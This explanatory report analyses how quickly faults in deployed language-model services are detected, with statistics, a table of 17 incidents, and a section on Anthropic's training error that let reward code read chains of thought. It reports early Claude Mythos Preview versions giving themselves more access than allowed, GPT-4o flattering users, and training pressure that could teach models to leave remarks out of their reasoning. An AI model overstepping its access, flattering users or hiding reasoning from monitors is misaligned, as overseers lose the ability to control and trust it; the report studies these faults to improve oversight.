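Two hypothetical faults show how much *D* can vary. In both, the developer accepts one false alarm per million observations, so ln(*A*) is about 13.8.

| | Nonsense rises from 0.01% to 5% of answers | Thumbs-down rises from 2.0% to 2.1% of ratings |
|---|---|---|
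| Evidence from one bad observation | 6.21 | 0.0488 |
| Evidence from one good observation | −0.051 | −0.00102 |
| Average evidence after the change (*D*) | 0.262 | 0.0000251 |
| Minimum delay | About 53 answers | About 550,000 ratings |

Nonsensical answers were so rare before the update that three close together are enough to trigger an alarm. If 5% of answers are now nonsense, three appear in about 60 answers. A thumbs-down is much weaker evidence because users also gave them before the update. Their number has risen only from about 20 to about 21 per thousand ratings, so detecting the increase takes roughly 10,000 times as many observations as detecting the nonsense.

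The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. If thumbs-down ratings rose only half as much, to 2.05%, the developer would need about four times as many ratings to detect the increase. The tolerance for false alarms matters much less because it affects the delay only logarithmically. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer lengthens the delay by only half.

These delays are counted in observations, so their length in time depends on how fast observations arrive. Xie and colleagues simulated a noisy measurement whose average rose by a tenth of its standard deviation, too little to see in a graph. CUSUM detected the change after 60 observations. That would take two months with daily readings, or one second at 60 readings per second. When they halved the threshold, CUSUM raised a false alarm hundreds of observations before the change.

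### How many questions does an evaluation need?

Before a release, developers usually compare two evaluation scores instead of watching a stream of ratings. Suppose the old version answers 80% of questions correctly and the new one 77%, a drop about as large as the one that a length limit caused in Claude Code in 2026. The developer wants a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects a real drop of this size 80% of the time. The number of questions for each version is then

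n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 2,900 questions. Many fewer are enough for a large drop, and many more are necessary for a small one.

| Drop in accuracy | Questions needed per version | Chance that 500 questions detect it |
|---|---|---|
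| 80% to 70% | About 290 | 96% |
| 80% to 77% | About 2,900 | 21% |
| 80% to 79% | About 26,000 | 6% |

With a 500-question test, a developer would catch the three-point drop only about one time in five. A normal-looking score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the new version is as good as the old one.

The calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Developers can do better by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions:

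| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 735 | 65 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 165 |

The scores are again 80% and 77%. Using only those totals, the developer would calculate that a gap this large arises by chance about 10% of the time, which isn't convincing. But the 900 questions on which the versions agree don't help determine which is better. If the versions were equally good, each would win about half of the other 100, as with coin tosses. The actual split is 65 to 35, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the same data give strong evidence of a regression.

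Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built a paired test on this principle, which the statistician McNemar published in 1947. They stored part of a Llama 3.1 model's calculations in a less precise form to save computing power, and its accuracy fell by 0.79%. The ordinary comparison couldn't distinguish the drop from noise. Under the paired test, the probability of such a result by chance was less than one in 50,000. Across several collections of questions, they could reliably detect drops as small as 0.3%.

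Pairing helps more when the versions disagree less often. If they disagree on 10% of questions, detecting the three-point drop requires about 860 questions instead of 2,900, and 500 questions would catch it 57% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two models' scores are only moderately correlated and pairing reduces the variance by just a third. The method therefore works best for small updates and changes to the serving stack, which leave most answers unchanged. Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree. This let them cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions.

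Some disagreement between versions is normal even without a fault. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change a model's answers, and Kübler and colleagues cite experiments in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% under changes that should have made no difference. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a large number of changed answers as a regression unless clearly more of them got worse than got better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a sensible safeguard, which is to run the comparison on two samples from the same model and confirm that it finds no difference.

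Many evaluations are less precise than they look. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions. DROP is therefore only as informative as about 1,000 unrelated questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 24–43% of the time, and engineers might start to ignore real alarms.

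### Why large services still miss faults

A service that collects a million ratings a day would have 550,000 in about 13 hours. But one false alarm per million ratings would mean one a day, and the developer would probably want far fewer. If it accepts only one a year, *A* rises to 365 million and the delay to about 785,000 ratings, or 19 hours. A shortage of data is therefore a poor explanation for lags of several weeks at a company with millions of users. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI took hours to notice ChatGPT's nonsense, when 53 answers might have been enough.

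One reason for the difference is that normal behaviour isn't constant. The calculation assumes a steady thumbs-down rate of 2.0%, but the real rate changes from day to day with the mix of users and tasks. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A rise to 2.1% then looks like an ordinary bad day, however many people vote, and each day provides roughly one useful observation. For a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution,

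D = (size of the shift)² / (2 × variance)

which is 0.5 per day in this example. With one false alarm a year, the minimum delay is ln(365)/0.5, or about 12 days instead of 19 hours. If the daily variation were twice as large, the delay would be 47 days. Anthropic hasn't published its own figures for this variation, but modest amounts of it are enough to produce delays like those of August 2025.

Observations are also less independent than the simple formula assumes. Sticky routing could produce 100 bad answers in one conversation, which would be much weaker evidence than one bad answer in each of 100 conversations. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing for a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones. It also warns that behaviour may keep changing after the change begins, as the misrouting did when its share rose from 0.8% to 16%.

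An A/B test avoids most of the daily variation, because the two groups give their ratings on the same days. This comparison is no longer possible once everybody has the new version. A developer could preserve it by keeping a small group of users on the old version for a few weeks, but would have to run both versions during that time.

Outside observers also have to allow for fluctuations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token each time and recording the probabilities the service reported for it. Some services fluctuated a lot even in normal use, so the study counted a change only if the measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also passed a fixed minimum. It found 37 likely changes. Such a strict rule prevents most false alarms, but it would miss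 a small regression in a service that already fluctuates.

Averaging over all users can also hide a fault that is severe for a few of them. Suppose users gave a thumbs-down to 10% of misrouted answers and 2% of all others. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would rise only to 2.064%, and detecting that rise would take about 1.3 million ratings. If the developer looked separately at answers from the unsuitable servers, about 164 ratings would be enough. The service would collect those 164 by the time it had about 20,500 ratings in all, so the separate count would detect the problem 65 times faster.

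Dilution also makes faults harder to detect with evaluations. If Anthropic had run an evaluation on its public servers in early August and every misrouted answer had been wrong, a normal score of 80% would have fallen to 79.4%. An unpaired comparison would have needed about 62,000 questions per version to detect that drop reliably. In the worst hour on 31 August, when more requests were misrouted, the score would have fallen to 67%, and 180 questions would have been enough to detect the drop.

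To find a diluted fault, the developer has to divide the traffic by whatever the fault depends on. Misrouting depended on the type of server, and the caching bug in Claude Code on whether a session had been idle for an hour. Trying many divisions increases false alarms, but the developer can compensate by raising *A*, and even a thousandfold increase in *A* lengthens the delay by only half. The greater obstacle is recording the right details for each complaint. OpenAI's improved feedback command for Codex recorded such details. Anthropic had more difficulty in August 2025 because its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Willison quotes the company's explanation that this protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs.

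If a fault doesn't affect the metric, *D* is zero, the detection delay is infinite, and more data can't help. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude wrote a broken line and then repaired it, the session would get full marks on a test that scores only the finished program, although a programmer watching might be annoyed by the wait. A fault can even improve the metric, as in the A/B test of GPT-4o, where users preferred the more flattering model.

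Many metrics fall between these extremes and register only part of a fault. Itkin measured the effect in software that looks for hallucinations, or invented facts, as a model writes. In theory, the available signals should allow detection about 1.3 tokens after a hallucination begins, with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The better detectors missed more than two-thirds of hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch the rest. The main reason was that the detector's score captured only about 22% of the divergence in the signals, which by itself makes detection about 4.5 times slower. Recalibrating the score couldn't recover the rest. Detecting a regression across a service is a different task, but a poor metric delays it in the same way.

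Testing the code directly can be much quicker than evaluating the quality of answers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) in Anthropic's account of the compiler fault. A unit test could have compared the approximate method of finding likely tokens with an exact one, without anyone judging Claude's prose. But the test would have had to run on TPUs under the right conditions, because the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

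In response to the corrupted output, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. If such characters normally appear in one English answer in a million and a new fault raises the rate to one in 400, CUSUM would need only about 810 answers to detect the fault.

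## Do the incidents together show that conspicuous failures are caught sooner?

Across 17 documented faults in ChatGPT, Codex, Claude and Grok, most of those that people could recognise from a single reply ended within about a day, while most subtle faults lasted for days, weeks or months. The evidence is better on how long the faults lasted than on how soon the developers noticed them.

### The faults side by side

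Two of the 17 faults received little public attention. One affected programmers who ask Claude for "structured outputs", which are answers in a fixed format, such as a form with named fields. Some of these outputs were worse than usual from 16:10 UTC on 22 April 2026 until 01:59 the next morning. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) reproduces the short notice that Anthropic posted more than 19 hours after the fault ended.

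The other was in Codex and lasted about 100 days. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch describes a security routine, first released on 1 October 2025, that deleted some of the user's settings whenever Codex started. Programs use these settings to find shared libraries of code. Without them, a program that Codex ran could fall back on a slower library or do its calculations on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, often without showing an error. One test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

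The table counts each fault separately, even when several affected one product at the same time. Salience refers to a typical bad output.

| Fault | Salience | Share affected | Onset | Onset to detection | Full repair | Total duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes nonsense | Conspicuous | Not published | 20 Feb 2024 | At most about 7 hours | 21 Feb 2024 | About 8 to 23 hours |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" | Conspicuous | Not published | 14 May 2025 | At most about 12 hours | 14 or 15 May 2025 | 6 to 30 hours |
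| Grok praises Hitler | Conspicuous | Not published | 7 July 2025 | 1 to 13 hours | 8 July 2025 (replies switched off) | 16 hours |
| Claude inserts foreign characters | Conspicuous | Small, exact share not published | 25 Aug 2025 | Probably under 2.5 days | 2 Sept 2025 | 8 days |
| Codex switches language mid-answer | Conspicuous | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published | Not published | Planned for early Nov 2025 | Not published |
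| Claude gives worse structured outputs | Subtle | Not published | 22 April 2026 | Not published | 23 April 2026 | 10 hours |
| Grok's answers become more partisan | Subtle | Not published | 4 to 6 July 2025 | Not published | 8 July 2025 or later | At least 2 days |
| Claude Code writes worse code under a length limit | Subtle | Potentially all users | 16 April 2026 | At most 4 days | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |
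| GPT-4o flatters heavily | Subtle, but absurd in some replies | Not published | 24 April 2025 | About 3 days | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | Subtle | Sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March 2026 | Under 15 days | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude's software drops likely words | Subtle | Not published | 26 Aug 2025 | At most 10 days | 12 Sept 2025 | 17 days |
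| Claude Code reasons less by default | Subtle | Users who kept the default | 4 March 2026 | Known in advance | 7 April 2026, perhaps 20 April | 34 days, perhaps 47 |
| Claude requests go to unsuitable servers | Subtle | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 5 Aug 2025 | 14 to 30 days | 18 Sept 2025 | 44 days |
| Codex deletes users' settings | Subtle | Some set-ups | 1 Oct 2025 | Probably 30 to 100 days | January 2026 | At least 100 days |
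| GPT-4o flatters mildly | Subtle | Not published | Late March 2025 | Up to a month | August 2025 | Over 4 months |
| GPT-5 models mention goblins | Subtle | Not published | 12 Nov 2025 or earlier | 18 days or less, if it began in November | After 29 April 2026 | At least 5½ months |
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump | Subtle | Not published | Not published | Not published | February 2025 | Not published |

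The table leaves out the 2019 experiment in which a flipped sign led a model to write explicit text, because the model never reached users. It also leaves out declines that no developer has confirmed and the small Codex problems that have no dates.

ChatGPT's nonsense replies and Grok's two episodes of offensive replies all ended within about 30 hours. Of the 11 subtle faults with a known duration or a known minimum, only the structured outputs fault ended that quickly, and the median duration was at least 17 days. The developers knowingly tolerated two of the 11, GPT-4o's mild flattery and Claude Code's lower default. Without those two, the median is still at least 15 days.

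Luck is an unlikely explanation. If visibility made no difference, three faults picked at random from these 14 would have a 1 in 91 chance of all being among the four shortest. The true chance is somewhat higher, because several of the faults overlapped and a single investigation sometimes ended more than one.

The detection lags are weaker evidence. Most of the figures for subtle faults are upper limits, and a lag of "up to a month" is compatible with detection on the first day. Only three subtle faults have a usable minimum:

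- OpenAI took about three days to accept that GPT-4o's heavy flattery was a fault, although its chief executive had remarked on the flattery earlier.
- Anthropic took at least 14 days to start investigating complaints from the period of the misrouted requests.
- OpenAI probably took at least 30 days to recognise the deleted settings in Codex, since its investigation published on 31 October 2025 didn't mention them.

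The minimum detection lag for each of the three subtle faults is longer than the 13-hour maximum for the three quickest conspicuous faults. But long lags are easier to document than short ones because unanswered complaints accumulate, so these three faults may have taken longer to detect than typical subtle faults.

### The exceptions

Claude's stray Thai and Chinese characters were conspicuous but rare, and they lasted eight days on one model. The language switching in Codex was also conspicuous but rare. Without knowing when it began, we can't tell whether it was another exception to the pattern of conspicuous failures being caught sooner.

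The length limit in Claude Code's system prompt was hard to notice but lasted only four days, because engineers were already investigating earlier complaints.

The structured outputs fault ended even faster, and Anthropic hasn't explained how it found the problem. Customers usually pass such outputs to other programs, which may fail if an answer is poor, so those failures could have revealed the fault before any reader noticed it. Anthropic's staff were probably also watching for problems, since the fault ended on the day Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code problems.

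In one of these exceptions, the length limit, and perhaps in a second, the structured outputs, someone was already looking for problems. An active search can find a failure quickly even when its symptoms are faint.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

Conspicuous faults might have ended sooner for reasons other than being easy to recognise. They may have been easier to undo, more public, more embarrassing or more widespread. We can't separate these explanations using the two Grok cases, because the replies were public and offensive, and xAI could also stop them quickly. It reversed the edit to the system prompt in May, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and switched Grok's replies off in July.

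#### Ease of repair

Ease of repair doesn't seem to be the main reason some incidents were shorter than others. Claude Code's lower default lasted 34 days, although a developer could fix it by changing one setting. ChatGPT's nonsense came from low-level code and ended within a day. This comparison isn't decisive, because OpenAI may have fixed the nonsense simply by withdrawing the faulty change.

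An easy repair also shortens only the time after somebody finds the fault. In the Codex case, 99 of the 100 days passed before johnzfitch reported the cause, so an easier repair could have saved at most about a day. It would have helped more with Claude's misrouted requests, because the fix took the last 14 of the 44 days to reach every customer. Ease of repair therefore explains part of some total durations, but it can't explain the difference in detection lags.

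#### Public outputs

Unlike Grok's public replies, ChatGPT's nonsense appeared in private chats, but OpenAI still noticed it within about seven hours. Users had posted examples publicly, and press coverage soon followed. The AI Incident Database entry *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs* lists five news reports, including one that India Today published while OpenAI was still investigating.

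That kind of publicity is partly a result of salience, because people share replies that are obviously absurd. Treating it as a separate cause would understate the effect of salience.

A public but subtle fault would be a better test. The closest example is Grok's shift towards partisan answers in early July 2025. Anyone on X could read those answers, but they continued for at least two days. This suggests that publicity alone isn't enough for a fault to be caught quickly, though the evidence is weak because xAI may have wanted Grok to answer that way.

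Publicity could still have mattered a great deal in detecting Grok's praise of Hitler, which hostile threads tended to bring out. If such replies were rare at first, they would have been hard to find in private conversations, whereas many people could see even a single one on X.

#### Damage to reputation

Concern for its reputation surely influenced how quickly xAI acted when Grok praised Hitler, but Grok kept replying for at least three hours after xAI had noticed the problem. ChatGPT's nonsense was embarrassing but hardly a scandal, and it ended about as quickly.

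Claude's misrouted requests are more informative. Customer complaints gave Anthropic strong reasons to fix them, but it still took at least two weeks to begin investigating. It lacked clear evidence, and later thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Once developers know about a fault, its importance affects how quickly they fix it. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services lasted longest, because engineers often left them unresolved. High-severity incidents took longer than medium ones, perhaps because they were harder to fix. OpenAI's goblin problem was harmless, so low priority probably prolonged it too, and we can't tell from this case how much of the delay came from subtlety alone.

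#### The number of people affected

GPT-4o's mild flattery was in ChatGPT's default model for more than four months, so it reached a huge number of people, yet OpenAI may have needed a month to recognise it. Wide exposure therefore doesn't guarantee quick detection, and the stray characters in Claude's answers show that an obvious symptom doesn't either.

The two properties multiply. If a service gives *N* replies a day, a rough estimate of the number of useful reports is

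reports per day = N × p × s × c

where *p* is the share of replies with the fault, *s* the share of readers who recognise a bad reply, and *c* the share of those readers who report it. Suppose that *N* is 10 million and that one in a thousand people who recognise a fault reports it.

| Invented fault | Replies affected (*p*) | Readers who recognise a bad reply (*s*) | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
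| Common nonsense | 1% | 90% | 90 |
| Rare nonsense | 0.01% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Slight flattery in every reply | 100% | 0.01% | 1 |

Rare nonsense and universal flattery produce almost the same number of reports. The nonsense would still be easier to confirm, because an engineer can see from one garbled reply that something is broken, whereas one complaint about flattery looks like a matter of taste.

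Prevalence is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because neither OpenAI nor xAI has published the share of replies affected in the three cases detected most quickly. If those faults were also the most common, their conspicuousness may explain less of why they were caught so soon.

#### Differences between companies

The three conspicuous faults caught most quickly occurred at OpenAI and xAI, while six of the 12 subtle ones occurred at Anthropic, so a difference between the companies could be mistaken for an effect of visibility. But the pattern also appears within OpenAI, where nonsensical output lasted hours, heavy flattery lasted days and mentions of goblins lasted months.

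Two faults at Anthropic allow a closer comparison. The one that produced foreign characters began on 25 August 2025, and the one that dropped likely words began a day later. Both were in the software that serves Claude, and the same engineers were presumably looking for both. The more obvious fault ended on 2 September, three days before Anthropic fixed the other for most of the affected models and ten days before it fixed the last one. This supports the idea that conspicuous faults are caught sooner, although the second fault was also unusually hard to reproduce.

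No rival explanation accounts for the whole pattern. ChatGPT's nonsensical replies are the best single evidence that conspicuous failures are caught sooner, since OpenAI noticed them quickly without a public feed or a scandal. For Grok, the published facts don't show how much of the fast detection was due to how conspicuous the symptoms were and how much to publicity or offence.

### Faults missing from the comparison

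A list like this includes a fault only if somebody found it and wrote about it before the list was made. The faults that take longest to detect are therefore the most likely to be missing, a bias that statisticians call right truncation.

Suppose a developer introduces three faults on the first day of every month for two years, and a researcher then lists all the faults found so far.

| Type of fault | Time to find it | Introduced | Found by the end of two years |
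|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 1 day | 24 | 24 |
| Subtle | 1 month | 24 | 24 |
| Very subtle | 18 months | 24 | 7 |

The true average for the two subtle types of fault is 9.5 months. In the researcher's list it is (24 × 1 + 7 × 18) ÷ 31, or about 4.8 months. The average for conspicuous faults is still one day, so truncation makes the gap between conspicuous and subtle faults look smaller than it is.

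The researcher could correct the average by counting each 18-month fault about 3.4 times (24/7), because only seven of the 24 made the list. Weighting can't account for faults that take more than two years to find, because the list contains none of them. The real cases can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how many faults are still undiscovered. For example, a fault introduced in mid-September 2026 would still be unknown in early December if it took as long to find as the one in Codex.

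The Codex fault almost didn't make the list, and its dates are available largely because one user traced the cause and published them. OpenAI's October investigation evaluated every command-line version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, which introduced the fault. It found no loss of performance, probably because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. Tibo also reported that Codex sometimes retried slow commands with increasingly long time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. johnzfitch lists timeouts among the effects of the missing settings, so some of those commands may have been slow for that reason.

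Unreported quick fixes bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Newspapers cover a chatbot that writes gibberish for six hours, but if a model becomes slightly worse for the same time, the developer may repair it and tell nobody. The structured outputs fault got a short notice that didn't explain the cause or how Anthropic found the fault.

This bias could be large. If 80 subtle faults lasted one day each and 20 lasted 30 days each, their average duration would be 6.8 days. If the developer publicly reported 5% of the short faults and half of the long ones, outsiders would see four short faults and ten long ones, with an average duration of 21.7 days, about three times the true average.

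The incidents also leave out faults caught before release. A tester can recognise a conspicuous fault from a single bad reply, so developers presumably catch more of these in testing. The conspicuous faults that reach the public have escaped that check, and may be harder to catch than most such faults.

These biases don't predictably cancel out. Truncation and the omission of faults caught before release both make the speed advantage in detecting conspicuous faults look smaller, while unreported quick fixes make it look larger. The unreported fixes cast the most doubt on the pattern, because a developer could be repairing many subtle faults within hours without outsiders knowing.

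### What larger studies found

Internal company records avoid some of these problems because engineers also log incidents that never make the news. Chen and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative AI services with an equal number from its other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
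| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigation | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Incidents in the generative AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate, though Microsoft didn't disclose how long its unit of time is. They were also almost three times as likely to be found by people, whether engineers or customers.

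One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. It counted a call that returned gibberish on time as a success, so it would not have detected that kind of failure.

Immature monitoring may explain the gap just as well as hidden symptoms do. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Generative AI services had about 26 distinct monitors per 100 incidents reported by monitors, compared with 74 for other services, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software.

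Incidents that monitors detected also ended sooner than those people reported. Monitors often attach a troubleshooting guide and identify the failing service, which speeds up the repair. Engineers passed 14.3% of human-reported incidents from one team to another, compared with 9.3% of those detected by monitors. But monitors may catch the problems that are easiest to fix, so the difference doesn't show that automatic detection alone saved the time.

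*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* covers a later period, April to June 2025, and only severe incidents on one Microsoft platform. Monitors caught 115 of the 156 incidents, or 74%, before customers reported them. The two studies cover different services and levels of severity, so the difference between 61.7% and 74% does not show that detection improved.

The later study is also weak evidence about faults in a model's output. All 156 incidents involved an error code, and 115 had the general code for a server failure. Engineers attributed only about five to invalid outputs caused by wrong settings. A model that still answered every request promptly but had become slightly less accurate would rarely appear in such a collection.

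The study defines detection time as the time from onset to detection, which is missing from the public cases, but it publishes only the time from onset to mitigation. A quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and 49 hours in May. Its engineers found that low traffic and permissive alarm thresholds delayed detection, and they recommend thresholds that adapt to each service.

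Even these large collections omit faults that nobody has discovered. Chen and colleagues also excluded incidents that were still active, because engineers hadn't finished recording their causes and repairs.

Neither study measures how conspicuous the symptoms were. Chen and colleagues had two people sort severe incidents by symptom, and the two agreed closely, but the category for poor responses doesn't separate gibberish from a slight loss of quality. They also don't report how long each type took to detect. Microsoft could test the pattern by asking people to rate how conspicuous a typical bad output from each incident is, without telling them how long detection took, and then comparing the ratings with the detection times in its records.

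## What happened when a fault had no visible symptom?

While Anthropic was training three Claude models, a technical error let scoring software read text that the company had meant to keep from it. The error affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody could have discovered it by using the finished model. It is the clearest documented example of a silent fault, though Anthropic's account does not include the date the company noticed it. The Codex fault that deleted users' settings was also nearly silent, and its dates are much better known.

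### What the scorers could read

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, for defending software against attack. Like other recent Claude models, it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in training environments. Each environment combines a task with code that scores the result, and each attempt is called an episode.

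Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that in some environments the reward code could also see the chain of thought. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the scorer was a preference model, a kind of reward model. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the 8% figure is for Mythos Preview alone.

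Anthropic wanted to keep the reasoning out of the scores because its researchers read it for clues about how a model reached its answer. If the score depends on the reasoning, training will favour reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is informative. For example, if two attempts at totalling travel expenses produce the same spreadsheet, differences in their reasoning should not affect their scores.

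| Reasoning before the spreadsheet | Score for the spreadsheet alone | Score if the scorer also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that two receipts are unreadable and that the amounts are guesses | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Doesn't mention the receipts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A scorer that sees only the spreadsheet gives the attempts equal scores. One that also reads the reasoning scores the first 0.04 lower than the second, perhaps because guessing looks careless. The gap is the same as in the invented example of the flattering reply, so training of the same strength would multiply the odds of the second version by about 7.4. The spreadsheets would be no more accurate, but researchers would lose the remark that warned them about the guesses.

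### Why users had nothing to notice

A customer who used Opus 4.6 saw its answers and at most a summary of its reasoning. If the error had any effect, it might have been a missing remark like the one about the receipts. A reader can't tell whether a remark is missing because training discouraged it or because there was no reason to make it.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with earlier models wouldn't have helped much either, because they differed in many other ways, and any change in its reasoning could have come from one of those differences. To isolate the error's effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model again without the error.

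The number of users made no difference, because people can't report a bad reply if they can't recognise it as bad. This applies to a public model like Opus 4.6 as well as to one with few users, like Mythos Preview.

Anthropic checked its training for other problems. Before training, it examined environments for loopholes that would let a model score well without doing the task, and for instructions that didn't match the scoring. During training, it monitored episodes for bad behaviour. In a test on known examples of models exploiting loopholes, one key component of this monitoring caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. But an episode's text can look normal while the wrong software is reading it, so even excellent monitoring of this kind could miss the error.

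Mythos Preview also had a fault that people could see. Early versions sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task, such as giving themselves more access than they should have had. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version on 24 February and noticed the behaviour in ordinary work. Anthropic then added training environments that penalised it. All of this happened in the 42 days before the company published its reports on 7 April. The fault was only partly corrected, and the released model still occasionally acted this way.

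### When did the error begin, and when did Anthropic find it?

The known dates put some limits on the timeline.

| Date (2026) | Event | What follows for the error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February at the latest | Opus 4.6 is in public use | The error had begun earlier, during that model's training |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos Preview | Training continued after this date, so some affected episodes may be later |
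| 7 April | Anthropic discloses the error | Anthropic had detected it by now |

The error began at least 57 days before Anthropic disclosed it. The true interval is longer by however much of Opus 4.6's training came after the error began. Anthropic could have found the error weeks before disclosing it, so this interval doesn't show how long detection took.

A second, smaller error helps to narrow down when Anthropic detected the larger one. It also exposed chains of thought (CoT) during the training of Opus 4.6, but in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cites the Opus 4.6 system card for this error in its essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and it would probably have described both errors in this card if it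 had already known about the larger one. It therefore most likely detected the larger error between early February and 7 April.

That inference depends on Anthropic having been open about what it knew, and it doesn't establish how long the error took to detect. Redwood writes that the error went unnoticed for a long time, which is plausible because it affected three models. But companies often train models in parallel, so the three training periods may have overlapped.

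Anthropic disclosed the rarer error first, even though the other affected a far greater share of training. The more common error would have been easier to find only for someone who was already inspecting what the scorers received.

The end of the fault is equally hard to date. Correcting the reward code fixes future training but doesn't change the models people already use. If the error changed how Opus 4.6 reasons, that change remained after Anthropic fixed the code. It could also reach later models, because Anthropic trains them on transcripts from earlier ones. OpenAI's goblin problem persisted in GPT-5.5 in a similar way.

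### Was Anthropic's process inadequate?

Anthropic had already found one case in which Opus 4.6's reasoning was exposed to scoring, and Redwood argues that it should then have changed its procedures to prevent the same kind of mistake from recurring. Redwood also points to an older model, Opus 4, whose reasoning had been exposed too. It attributes that case to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid the practice, rather than to a technical error like the other two.

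Redwood thinks a few hours of one person's work should have been enough to notice the larger error while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It thinks a couple of weeks' work should have been enough to set up a process that would catch most faulty environments before use. It suspects that many groups were building environments at the same time and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. Redwood calls this explanation wild speculation, and it had no inside knowledge of how Anthropic organised the work.

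Redwood's complaint depends more on when Anthropic found the smaller error than on the size of either error. Staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, so if Anthropic found the smaller error shortly before it released Opus 4.6, much of Mythos Preview's training may already have taken place. Searching promptly for similar errors might then have protected only the later episodes, which would weaken part of the complaint. The complaint is much stronger if Anthropic found the error well before the release.

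Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks for a model of that ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the exposure, accepted that the company's safety case relied little on the chain of thought, and didn't consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work as a whole. The two sides disagree less about the harm done than the essay's title suggests. Redwood's main worry is that an organisation that can't keep its scorers from reading the wrong text may make other mistakes that go unnoticed, including in the tests it uses to judge whether a model is safe.

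### Did the exposure change the models?

Possibly not. Reward code that can read the reasoning doesn't have to use it. If the code for an office task only checks whether the spreadsheet contains the correct total, then

R(y, c) = R(y) for every chain of thought *c*

where *y* is the finished work and *R* the reward. The score is the same whatever the model wrote beforehand, so the exposure gives training no reason to change the reasoning. Many computer and office tasks have results that software can check in this way, and so do many problems in science and maths.

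This defence works less well for preference models, because they judge all the text they receive as a whole. A preference model that has learned to value careful work might give a lower score when the text admits to guessing, even if it is supposed to judge only the result. Anthropic accepts that the exposure would have put some supervision on the chains of thought, but it hasn't published how often a preference model did the scoring. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which the error changed a score, and the actual figure could be far smaller.

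Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. It considers some effect plausible, particularly on how much the model can work out without writing it down, or leave out of what it writes.

In one partly reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This suggests that the useful content of the reasoning was in its ordinary meaning, which a paraphrase preserves. But the test covered only maths, and most of the affected areas involved other kinds of work. It also couldn't show whether the model had left a remark out of its reasoning.

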